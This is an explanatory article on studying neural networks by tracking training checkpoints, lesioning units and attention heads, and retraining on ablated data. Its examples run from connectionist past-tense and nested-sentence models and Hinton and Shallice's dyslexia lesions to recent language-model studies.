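# Studying neural networks by tracking their training, damaging them and retraining them on altered data

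## Three ways to experiment on a network that learns

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Nobody writes the rules it uses to read a word or finish a sentence. Instead, a training procedure adjusts thousands, millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. People can learn very little about how a network works by looking at these numbers, so researchers experiment on it. They track it as it learns, damage part of it, or retrain it on altered data. Connectionist psychologists, who built small networks in the 1980s and 1990s to explain how people learn, think and lose abilities, used all three methods. Researchers now use them on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out which training data matter, when they matter, and which data or internal parts are useless or harmful.

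### Units, weights and loss

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by its weight, and passes on a result. Bates and Elman (2002), in *Connectionism and the Study of Change*, describe how the perceptron, an early network with one layer of input units and one of output units, learns by example. Its weights start out random. The training procedure compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts each weight in proportion to its share of the error. Because one set of weights has to fit every example, training usually succeeds only when the weights capture what the examples have in common, and the network can then handle new inputs. Two layers are too few for some patterns (the standard example is "A or B but not both"),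 so later networks add layers between them.

The number that training reduces is the loss, a measure of error. Modern networks reduce it by gradient descent. For each weight the software computes the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if the weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

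One such update of all the weights is a training step.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "I like my coffee with cream and", an example from Trott's *How a model got its weights*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If that token is "sugar" and its probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms); if its probability was 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats. The average loss over many tokens falls during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a large body of general text. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) pretrained small models with 124 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens. Each run took 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens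 per step.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to the list (*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2026). Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "She liked the marinated lamb", a head can move information from "marinated" to "lamb", which helps distinguish the meat from the animal. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all.

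### Tracking, lesions and data ablation

Tracking means measuring the same thing at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments of one training run. It shows when the network learned something. The Pythia models, an open family made for this kind of work, come with 154 checkpoints per run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists one before training starts, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every thousand steps up to 143,000. The early checkpoints are closer together because so much changes early in training.

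Trott and a colleague tracked how well Pythia models separate the senses of ambiguous words such as "lamb" during training. The ability began to rise at about step 1,000, after some two billion tokens. At the same time, a few attention heads in the smallest model started to link the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. The timing suggests that these heads help produce the ability, but does not prove it.

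So Trott and his colleague also lesioned the networks, which means disabling some of a network's units, weights, heads or layers and measuring what it can no longer do. Lesioning, also called ablation, shows what a network relies on in its present state. They disabled the suspect heads at every checkpoint and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads. Disabling the suspect heads did more damage, except at the earliest checkpoints, where the models had not yet developed the ability. The models still kept some of the ability, especially the larger ones, in which several heads did overlapping work.

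The random heads are essential to that design, since almost any damage does some harm. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports lesions of each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, using one set of examples to pick out the important heads and another to test them. On the second set, lesioning the five top-ranked heads did more damage than lesioning random heads or heads from the same layers, with 1,000 draws for each comparison. It remained doubtful whether the five heads served that task in particular. A null result is also hard to interpret if the test score is already at its minimum, because no lesion can lower it further.

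The method of damaging a network to study it comes from neurology. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost nearly all his speech but still understood what people told him, and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, who spoke fluently but understood little. Both men inferred what a brain region does from the abilities patients lost when it was damaged. A century later a group of psychologists and computer scientists, among them David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, applied the same reasoning to artificial networks. Most cognitive scientists at the time pictured the mind as a digital computer that applies exact rules to exact symbols, where each rule either applies or does not. The connectionists wanted to explain why people learn by degrees, make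 half-right errors and lose abilities by degrees after brain damage. As Bates and Elman explain, a connectionist network spreads each piece of knowledge over many units, so partial damage can produce partial loss. Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice later damaged a network that reads words to see whether it made the same errors as patients with a reading disorder.

A lesion doesn't show where the damaged part came from. To study that, researchers use data ablation: they remove or alter part of the training data, train again, and compare the result with a network trained on the full data. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every sentence with a construction like "a beautiful five days" and found that models still learned a good deal about it from related constructions such as "a few days". Their experiment doesn't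 show which heads or layers handle the construction. Unlike a lesioned network, which had already learned to use what was taken out, a network trained on ablated data never had the missing material and may have found another way to the same ability.

### What the second training run has to share with the first

Suppose D is the full training data and D′ the same data with the material in question taken out. The effect of the material is then

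average score after training on D − average score after training on D′

and everything else about the two sets of runs should be the same. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, spell out what such a difference means. A property of the data has a causal effect on a behaviour if a controlled change to that property changes the behaviour measurably. It need not be the only cause, and the behaviour need not vanish.

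The simplest way to make D′ is to delete text, but the second network then trains on less data, so a lower score could come from either the missing material or the shorter training. To avoid this problem, Nadkarni and colleagues took intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, replaced documents that mentioned certain facts with unrelated documents from slightly later in the training data, and repeated that stretch of training. Scores on facts they had not targeted barely moved, so a general loss of quality is an unlikely explanation for any drop on the targeted facts.

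Another approach is to trim both corpora to the same size, but corpora with the same number of lines can differ in their number of tokens. Jaap Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), describes corpora that were each filtered to remove one grammatical pattern and then cut to an equal number of lines. One filter, aimed at sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", removed 18.5% of all sentences. With line counts matched, that corpus had only 95.8% as many tokens as the full one, so the removed sentences were longer than average.

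Training sets of the same size can still differ in content. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing many documents also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects. These side effects sometimes improve a model's answers. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that support particular facts, and the model trained on the filtered text correctly answered some questions that the model trained on the full text had got wrong. Their explanation is that a model trained on little text about Warsaw no longer gives Warsaw as the capital of other countries, so Prague can rank first for the Czech Republic.

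Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they kept the direct examples and removed the 60,000 other sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, that a mathematical estimate ranked as most influential for that pattern. For the control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequency. They retrained both networks from the same initial weights, with the remaining text in the same order. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones, by a median of about 12 percentage points, and it did so for every pattern and in all five models they tested. Both networks lost the same amount of text, so the extra drop must come from which sentences were removed.

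### Why one run of each is not enough

Two training runs on identical data rarely end with the same weights. The weights start from random values and the data are shuffled, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-weight model that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of about 0.008 in final loss. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation. Fixing the seed does not always remove the variation. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint on the same data and still got different results, which they attribute to how the work is divided among many processors.

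Spreads like that do no harm when the effect is large, but they can reverse the conclusion when it is small. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on models trained on artificial data before ordinary text. At 3 billion weights and with three seeds, the benefit on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or help. Larger effects on two sentence-completion tests held up in all three seeds. Occasionally, a run also goes badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each, and two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in loss and ended as outliers. If one of those had been the only full-data run in a data ablation, the comparison would have been useless.

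In an invented example, a team suspects that certain sentences teach a model a point of grammar. It trains three networks on the full data, each with a different seed, and they score 82, 83 and 84 on a test. It then replaces the suspect sentences with unrelated text of the same length and trains three more, which score 79, 80 and 81. The averages are 83 and 80, so the estimated effect is 3 points. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only one of them puts the three lowest scores in the group trained on the altered data. If the replacement had made no difference, this result would therefore occur by chance once in 20 tries. A t-test, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, gives a range of about 0.7 to 5.3 points for the true effect.

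The team can conclude that the swap probably lowered the score by a few points for this kind of network. It cannot conclude that the sentences are the source of the ability, because a network trained without them still scores 80. It should also check how replacing an equal amount of randomly chosen text affects the score. If that lowers the average to 82, only 2 of the 3 points lost are due to the suspect sentences.

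Suppose it had paid for only one run of each. Depending on the seeds, it might have compared 82 with 81 and found a gap of 1 point, or 84 with 79 and found a gap of 5. It also couldn't have judged either gap, because a single run cannot show that the full-data runs differ from one another by up to 2 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which deals with a later stage of training called fine-tuning, treats a change of seed as the control condition because it shows how far scores move when the experimenter changes nothing of interest. Many published studies use too few seeds for lack of money. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed and list that among their limitations.

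*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) calls it risky to compare two systems by score distributions in which only the seed varies, because the seed is one setting among many and its effect depends on the network and the data. The objection has some force, since three runs that differ only in seed share a learning rate, a size and a test, and their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold if those were changed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who make the contested demand in *Position* that AI research centre on the training process, add that averaging over seeds is itself a decision to treat whatever differs between them as noise, though neither objection justifies relying on a single run.

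The result can also depend on when the effect is measured. Speck and Shepard kept paired runs identical to the last bit until step 200, when they changed one row in one batch. Using eight seeds, they inserted one short passage in some runs and a different one in others. Fifty steps later, models predicted the passage they had trained on better than models trained on the other passage did. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the first passage and 0.044 for the second, and it appeared in all eight seeds. At the end of training, they could no longer detect a difference. For the first passage, this is fair evidence of forgetting, since the final comparison could have detected an effect as small as 0.025 nats. For the second, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the original effect, so the whole benefit might have survived undetected.

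## Changing what early networks were taught: past-tense verbs and nested sentences

The order in which a network receives its training data can change what it learns, even if no data is removed. Connectionist psychologists argued about this in two well-known cases, a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs and one that learned sentences with nested clauses. In each case the main result depended on a training schedule the experimenters had chosen, and later researchers tested that result by changing the schedule and training again.

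### A network that learned past tenses

Young children often use the correct past tenses of common irregular verbs at first, such as "came" and "went". Later the same children also say "comed", "camed" and "goed". These errors fade over several years, so accuracy follows a U-shaped curve. Many linguists took the errors as proof that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely. Jean Berko also showed in 1958 that children who learn an invented verb such as "rick" will often say "ricked", a form they cannot have heard.

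Rumelhart and McClelland argued in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) that a network containing no rules could behave in the same way. Their network receives the sound of a verb's basic form, such as "come", and has to produce the sound of its past tense. Words vary in length, but the network has a fixed number of units, so the researchers needed a code that would fit any word and still record the order of its sounds. They split each word into overlapping groups of three, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. "Came" becomes (start, k, ay), (k, ay, m) and (ay, m, end).

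With 35 different sounds there are 35³ = 42,875 possible groups of three, too many for the computers of the time. Using a unit for each group would also have kept the network from applying what it learned about one group to a similar one. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the speaker makes it at the front or the back of the mouth. Each unit stands for a combination of three features, one for each sound in a group. For example, one unit turns on whenever a vowel stands between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air, as in "came". Every group turns on 16 of these units, along with most of the units for closely related combinations, so similar words produce overlapping patterns. The network has 460 units for the basic form and another 460 for the past tense.

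Each input unit connects directly to each output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all zero at the start. An output unit comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

where net is the sum of the weights from the input units that are on, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the response is. Training follows the perceptron's procedure, with steps of a fixed size. If an output unit is off but should be on, the weights from the active input units rise by 1 and the threshold falls by 1. If it is on but should be off, the changes go the other way. A correct unit keeps its weights.

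Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for 10 passes on the 10 most frequent verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. They kept 86 rarer verbs for testing.

To follow the network's answers during training, they gave each verb four candidate forms ("gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved" for "give") and scored how well each one accounted for the output units that were on. They estimated that letting the network choose among all possible strings of sounds throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time. During the first 10 passes, the score of the correct form for the common irregular verbs rose above 0.5, and the combined score of the "-ed" forms fell to about 0.1. When 410 new verbs were added at pass 11, the correct form's score fell quickly,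 and the "-ed" forms together scored higher until about pass 30. The correct form's score then recovered and kept rising until the end of training. The common regular verbs showed no dip.

The network also did fairly well on the 86 verbs it had never seen, getting more than 90% of the output features right. In this test Rumelhart and McClelland did let it produce its own answers. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was among the answers that scored above a set threshold. The network produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep", both "clung" and "clinged" for "cling", and "membled" for "mail".

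### Why the exceptions lost ground

Rumelhart and McClelland explain the dip with a network small enough to check by hand, with eight input units and eight output units. Each input switches on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either unit 7 or unit 8. The rule is to repeat the first two numbers and change the last from 7 to 8 or from 8 to 7, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. They made one of the 18 possible patterns an exception, so 1-4-7 stays 1-4-7.

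They first trained the network on the exception and a single regular pattern, 20 times each. It then got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. With only two patterns, neither stood out as the exception. Next they trained it on all 18, and after 10 passes it was replacing 7 with 8 in the exception too. This happened because the patterns share weights. Nine patterns switch on input unit 7, and eight of them strengthen its connection to output unit 8, while only the exception weakens it.

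The exception recovers because a correct answer causes no adjustment. Once the regular patterns produce few errors, most of the remaining corrections come from the exception, and they build up weights from units 1 and 4 that overcome the general tendency. After 40 passes through all 18 patterns, the network still got the last part of the exception wrong more than half the time, and only after 500 was it nearly always right. Mapping 1-4-7 to itself needs different weights depending on what else the network has to learn, so early success with it doesn't carry over.

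### The dispute over the schedule

Two of the first 10 verbs (20%) were regular, compared with 336 of the 420 (80%) in the enlarged set. The share jumped between pass 10 and pass 11, exactly where the dip begins. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated how abrupt the change was, but argued that children's vocabularies grow explosively at some point, so the change would look sudden on a scale of years. They also assumed that children can learn the past tense only of verbs they already know in the present tense, and so would start with the most common ones.

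Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), rejected this explanation of the errors. They argued that the experimenters had produced the dip by changing the training set, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump in the share of regular verbs when the errors begin. They also raised problems that no change to the training schedule could fix. For example, the three-sound code cannot represent certain words, and the network can learn rules that no human language has. Rumelhart and McClelland had also pointed out that the network, like children, tends to leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged. Pinker and Prince replied that rule-based theories explain this equally well.

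The 1986 results could not show whether the jump in vocabulary at pass 11 was necessary for the errors. The vocabulary grew 42-fold and became mostly regular at the same time, and the published curves come from one long run. If the jump was necessary, a network trained without it should not make the errors.

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman ran that experiment in work published in 1991 and 1993. They used invented verbs with four kinds of past tense: arbitrary (like "go" and "went"), unchanged ("hit"), with a different vowel ("sing" and "sang"), and with an added ending. Their network had a layer of units between input and output. In the first set of simulations the vocabulary stayed fixed throughout, with no jump in size, and the network still made "-ed" errors on verbs it had previously got right. The errors came and went at different times for different verbs, without one large dip for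 all irregular verbs together. The outcome depended on how many verbs of each kind there were and how often each one appeared. Arbitrary past tenses survived best if there were few of them and they appeared very often, as with "went" in English.

In the later simulations, the vocabulary started small and grew gradually. The network at first learned each verb separately and made few errors. It began adding "-ed" to verbs that don't take it only after the vocabulary passed a certain size. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) describes an earlier report of this work, in which the network also learned better overall with a growing vocabulary than when it was given everything at once.

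These results answered part of the objection by showing that a network can lose irregular forms and recover them without any sudden change in its training data, because regular and irregular verbs compete for the same weights. Pinker and Prince were right, however, that the size and timing of the 1986 dip depended heavily on the schedule, since a fixed vocabulary produced smaller and more scattered dips. Comparing these results with the 1986 network doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Plunkett and Marchman also changed the network and the verbs. Comparisons among their own simulations provide stronger evidence, because there they could vary the vocabulary without changing the network.

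Retraining could not show whether children learn this way. That depends on what children hear and say, and on whether a rule explains their speech better than a set of weights does. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, but they thought the debate had moved language research towards the statistics of what learners hear.

### Elman's network for nested sentences

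Forming the past tense involves one word at a time. Jeffrey Elman wanted to know whether a network could also learn grammar that links words far apart. In "The girls who the teacher has picked practice every afternoon", the verb "practice" has to agree with "girls", although "teacher" is closer.

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. At each step, its task is to predict the next word. After each word, the network copies the activity of its 70 hidden units, the units between input and output, to a set of context units. These feed back into the hidden units together with the next word, giving the network a memory of its previous state, which in turn reflects the state before that. Each word has an arbitrary code that doesn't indicate its meaning, whether it is a noun or a verb, or whether it is singular or plural.

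The sentences came from a small artificial grammar. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, who later rebuilt the experiment, give a nearly identical version, which in outline is:

- sentence → noun phrase + verb, or noun phrase + verb + noun phrase
- noun phrase → noun, or noun + relative clause
- relative clause → "who" + verb, or "who" + verb + noun phrase, or "who" + noun phrase + verb

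A noun phrase can contain a relative clause, which can contain another noun phrase, so clauses can nest without limit. Verbs agree with their subjects, and some verbs need an object while others cannot take one. One of Elman's examples is "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase".

When Elman trained the network on the full mixture of sentences from the start, it failed, even on its training sentences. It sometimes matched a main verb to a subject many words back but then got an easier case wrong. For instance, after "the boys who the girl", it might predict "chase" instead of "chases".

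The failure mattered because of an older argument about children. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who meets only correct sentences cannot, in general, work out which grammar produced them. Many researchers concluded that children must be born knowing much of what they need. Rohde (2004), in *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks*, explains that Gold's proof allows whole constructions to be missing from the input for any length of time. If sentences instead appear with steady probabilities, a learner can infer that a form it has never met is either wrong or very rare. A network that predicts the next word can use this evidence, because each wrong prediction raises its error, but Elman's network had the evidence and still did not learn.

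### Two remedies

Elman then divided the training into five phases. In each phase, the network went through a new set of 10,000 sentences five times. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from zero in the first phase to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. This time the network learned the grammar, and it also handled new sentences that tested a range of constructions.

Even a perfect network cannot predict the next word with certainty, since many verbs can follow a phrase like "boys who". So Elman compared the network's output with the actual probabilities of each word. He treated both as lists of numbers, or vectors, and computed the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect match gives 1.00, and the trained network averaged 0.852.

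He did not think children learn in this way, because they hear complex sentences from the beginning. Their memory and attention span do grow, however, so in a second experiment he used the full mixture throughout and limited the network's memory instead. At first he wiped the context units after every third or fourth word, Elman explains, by setting them all to 0.5. The interval then grew as follows:

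| Phase | Words between wipes | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4–5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5–6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6–7 | 5 |
| 5 | no wipes | 5 |

Phase 1 needed 12 passes to reach the level that the other network had reached in five, measured only on simple sentences. The later phases went quickly, and the final performance was as good as when the sentences were introduced in stages. A network that forgets everything after three or four words cannot learn a link across 10 words. It learns from short sentences and fragments first, so limiting its memory has much the same effect as filtering the data.

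Elman concluded from this that a child's limited memory may help with learning language, or even be necessary for it. The psychologist Elissa Newport had made a similar proposal, called "less is more". Elman acknowledged that on some other tasks, networks learn best when given all the data from the start, and get stuck when given only part of it.

### Rohde and Plaut's contrary results

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut set out to repeat the experiment with staged sentences, using a network of the same design with 6,936 weights. They made the language more like English by restricting which nouns go with which verbs. In their grammar, only dogs can bark, and when "walk" takes an object, the subject must be a human and the object a dog. They built six versions of the language. In one, much as in Elman's grammar, agreement was the only link between nouns and verbs, or between a relative clause and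 the rest of the sentence. In the other five, the restrictions on meaning always applied within a clause, and applied between a noun and its relative clause in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases.

For each version, they compared two training schedules of equal length, 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. One began with simple sentences and worked up to a set in which 75% had relative clauses. The other used that last set from the start. They ran each schedule 20 times per version, for a total of 240 runs.

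Starting with the full language gave better results overall than starting with simple sentences, which did not come out ahead in any of the six versions. The advantage of the full language grew as the link between clauses became stronger. These networks did learn the task. On the version closest to Elman's, their average error fell from 2.6 before training to 0.024, and their predictions were nearly perfect for sentences with up to one relative clause. Rohde and Plaut averaged only the best 16 of the 20 runs in each condition, which is a weakness because it leaves out the worst failures in both.

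They explain the result by how recurrent networks learn. Such a network learns links between neighbouring words first and then longer ones, without help from the experimenter. In real language, the words in between usually give weak clues about the distant word, which the network can use to learn the longer link. If it sees only simple sentences at first, it develops a way of representing them that it later has to rebuild.

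That account implies that starting small should help if the words in between carry no hints. Rohde and Plaut tested this with a grammar in which nothing in the relative clause, not even agreement, depends on the main clause. With 75% complex sentences, the two schedules still did equally well. The simple start did better only when every sentence was complex, with an error of 0.064 against 0.105. They regard such a language as quite unnatural.

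Elman's training settings seem to explain why his network failed on the full data. He used a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut used a rate of 0.004 and weights between −1 and 1. When they adopted settings close to his, both schedules gave poor results. The squared error was 0.088 for the full language and 0.107 for the simple start, compared with 0.0042 under their own settings. In a longer paper of 1999, they pointed especially to the tiny starting weights. Errors travel back through a network's weights, so if these are close to zero, the earlier layers receive almost no correction. They also found that limiting memory, like starting simple, hindered learning as the language became more like English.

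Elman reports that he repeated both the failure and the success several times, with different network designs, learning rates and ranges of starting weights. If so, one unlucky setting does not fully explain his results. But Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce his success even with settings like his, and they show that a network of this kind can learn such a grammar from the full data. This refutes the claim that starting small is necessary. Whether it helps seems to depend on the language and the settings, and Rohde and Plaut found a clear benefit only in a case they had built to produce one.

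### Early and late data in recent language models

Elman linked his result to the critical period, the years of childhood after which people find it much harder to learn a language fully. This may happen because the brain becomes less able to change as it matures, or because learning a first language itself fixes the connections that a second would need. Constantinescu and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) by training language models on two languages and varying when the second one began. A late start did not make the second language harder to learn, so learning a first language was not enough to cause a critical period in these models. The researchers could produce something like one only by adding a penalty partway through training that made the weights harder to change. The result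 fits the view that maturation causes the effect in people, but models cannot show that it does.

Order can still matter for other kinds of data. Several groups have found that briefly training a model on artificial sequences can improve what it later learns from text, though in one study mentioned above the benefit for grammar was too small to distinguish from chance. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, asked whether such data have to come first. Their artificial task imitates a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The model reads a list of operations, such as "add A, add B, remove, add C", and must predict what is left, here A and C. Nested clauses require a similar kind of memory, since the most recent subject still without a verb is the first to get one.

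They trained models with 135 million weights on 2.69 billion tokens of educational web text, adding a brief period of stack training before the text, at one of three points during it, or after it. Then they fine-tuned every model on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are three collections of such questions. The scores measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, up to a maximum of 100.

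| Stack training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before the text | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| After the text, lowest learning rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| After the text, highest learning rate | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |

Stack training gave the largest gains when it came before the text and smaller gains when it came partway through. The advantage from early training showed up at every checkpoint that Shinnick and colleagues tested, after billions of tokens of ordinary text. The loss on that text was about the same with or without the stack task, so an experimenter who tracked only the loss would have missed the effect.

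The content of the artificial data mattered too. Shinnick and colleagues kept the same lists of operations but changed "remove" to mean removing the oldest item, which turns the stack into a queue. Models trained first on the queue task reached a similar loss on text but did worse on the questions than models with no artificial training. It is therefore unlikely that training first on just any structured data would have worked as well. The gains from the stack task were also limited to questions in which each step depends on the one before. There was no consistent benefit on questions that require comparing or combining separate facts.

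Shinnick and colleagues' evidence on timing is less conclusive than their evidence on content. At the highest learning rate, stack training after the text lowered the MuSiQue score by 14.5 points, so it evidently damaged what the model had learned from text. At the lowest rate it did little damage but may also have taught the model little. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model becomes unable to learn from the stack task once it has learned language. The smaller gains from stack training partway through the text are stronger evidence that earlier is better, although those models also had less text left in which to use what the stack task had taught them, and their learning rate was already falling. The results for the 135-million-weight models rest on three pretraining runs per condition, each fine-tuned with three seeds. For a larger model, with 360 million weights, the researchers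 did only one pretraining run per condition, and the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA almost disappeared.

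## Damaging a network that reads: Hinton and Shallice's model of dyslexia

In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice published a study of how a skill breaks down once a network has learned it. They trained a network to work out the meanings of written words, continuing until it made no mistakes, and then damaged it in many different places. The damaged network's errors resembled those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage.

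### The puzzle of deep dyslexia

A patient with deep dyslexia may read "river" aloud as "ocean", or "night" as "sleep". In these semantic errors, the spoken word is related in meaning to the printed one. The same patients also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal", where the two words look alike. Some errors, such as "skirt" for "shirt", are both semantic and visual. Most of the patients cannot read invented words at all, and they find concrete words such as "table" easier than abstract ones such as "justice".

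Many researchers assume that these patients can no longer turn letters directly into sounds, and so have to go from letters to meaning and then to sound. This explains the trouble with invented words, which have no meaning, and makes semantic errors possible. It doesn't explain why someone who says "ocean" for "river" should also make visual errors, such as "sandals" for "scandal". Psychologists at the time drew the reading system as boxes joined by arrows, and most had to assume damage in several places to explain both kinds of error. Yet almost every known patient who made semantic errors also made visual ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, mention only three who made few or none.

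### From letters to meanings

Hinton and Shallice chose 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The network has 28 input units, each standing for one letter in one position, so "cat" turns on the units for C in first place, A in second and T in third. Its 68 output units stand for features of meaning, such as "has legs", "made of metal" or "found on farms", and each word has about 15 of these features on average.

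Words in the same category tend to share features, but a word's spelling is unrelated to its meaning. By the measures Hinton and Shallice used, 36% of all pairs of words look alike and 18% are alike in meaning. If these similarities were independent, 6.5% of pairs would be alike in both ways, and the actual figure is 6.2%.

The network has 40 intermediate units between the letters and the meanings. It also has 60 clean-up units, which receive signals from the meaning units and send signals back to them. This loop lets combinations of features affect other features. For instance, something that is green and found in woods is probably alive, though neither fact alone would show it. To keep the network small, Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between layers, about 3,300 in all.

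To read a word, the network starts with the units for its letters on and every other unit at 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. All the units then update seven times. The early updates produce a rough version of the meaning, which the clean-up loop gradually corrects. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the error over the last three updates. After about 1,000 passes through the 40 words, every feature came within 0.1 of its correct value.

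Each pattern of activity across the 68 meaning units can be treated as a point in a 68-dimensional space, with one coordinate per unit. An attractor is a point that the network moves towards from anywhere nearby and then stays at. An attractor's basin is the region from which the network reaches it. Training had made each of the 40 meanings an attractor.

### Lesions and errors

Hinton and Shallice removed random units from a layer, removed random connections between two layers, or added random noise to the weights. For each type and severity of damage they made 10 separate lesions and tested all 40 words after each one.

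The output of a damaged network seldom matches any meaning exactly, so Hinton and Shallice used the cosine, the same measure of similarity that Elman used for his predictions, to decide what counted as an answer. The output counted as a word if its cosine with that word's meaning was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than with any other meaning. Anything else was an omission. A wrong answer was a visual error if it shared at least one letter with the correct word, and a semantic error if it came from the same category. For "cat", the answer "cot" is a visual error, "dog" is a semantic error, "rat" is both (a mixed error) and "mug" is neither (an unrelated error).

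Many random answers would meet the standard of one shared letter, so Hinton and Shallice compared the number of each kind of error with the number of unrelated errors, and checked whether that ratio was higher than random answers would give. Visual, semantic and mixed errors were all more common than chance at every damage site except the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, where the network could lose the most connections without harm. Damage near the letters produced more visual errors, and damage near the meanings produced more semantic ones. But even damage confined to the clean-up loop, which receives no direct input from the letters, produced visual errors more often than chance. A single injury could therefore explain a combination of errors that most earlier theories had attributed to several injuries.

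The damaged network often kept part of a word's meaning when it could not identify the exact word. After Hinton and Shallice removed all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network read 40% of the words correctly. When it gave no answer, its output was closest to the average meaning of the right category 92% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 87.5% of cases, the output was closer to the right word than to any other word in that category. These two percentages come from only 24 words, since there is one way to remove every connection. Damage near the letters preserved less of the meaning. After Hinton and Shallice removed 30% of the connections from the letter units, the output was closest to the right category in 48% of the cases where the network gave no answer.

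The effect of a lesion in one trained network may not appear in another. After a lesion to the connections leading back from the clean-up units, Hinton and Shallice's network read 75% of the food words correctly but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A neurologist who saw this in a patient might suspect a brain region for food. When Hinton and Shallice trained a second network from different random weights and made the same lesion, it showed no such advantage for food words.

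### How neighbouring attractors produce both kinds of error

Suppose that meanings lie on a flat map instead of in 68 dimensions. "Cat" is 9 km east and 5 km north, "dog" is 9 km east and 8 km north, and "cot" is 1 km east and 5 km north. The network always moves to the nearest of the three. The border between the basins of "cat" and "cot" therefore runs at 5 km east, and the border between "cat" and "dog" runs at 6.5 km north.

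It is hard to make a network produce very different outputs from similar inputs. The letters C-A-T and C-O-T therefore lead to nearby starting points, say 5.5 and 4.5 km east, both about 5.5 km north. This causes no errors in the intact network, because the points lie on opposite sides of a border and the clean-up loop pulls them apart.

If damage to the loop moves this border from 5 to 6 km east, the letters C-A-T lead to "cot", a visual error, even though the damage is entirely within the system for meanings. If it moves the northern border from 6.5 down to 5 km, the same letters lead to "dog", a semantic error. Damage nearer the letters moves the starting point instead of the borders, and the starting point can end up on the wrong side of either border. Visual errors arise because words that look alike start close together, and semantic errors because words with similar meanings have neighbouring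 attractors. "Rat" resembles "cat" in both appearance and meaning, which makes mixed errors likely.

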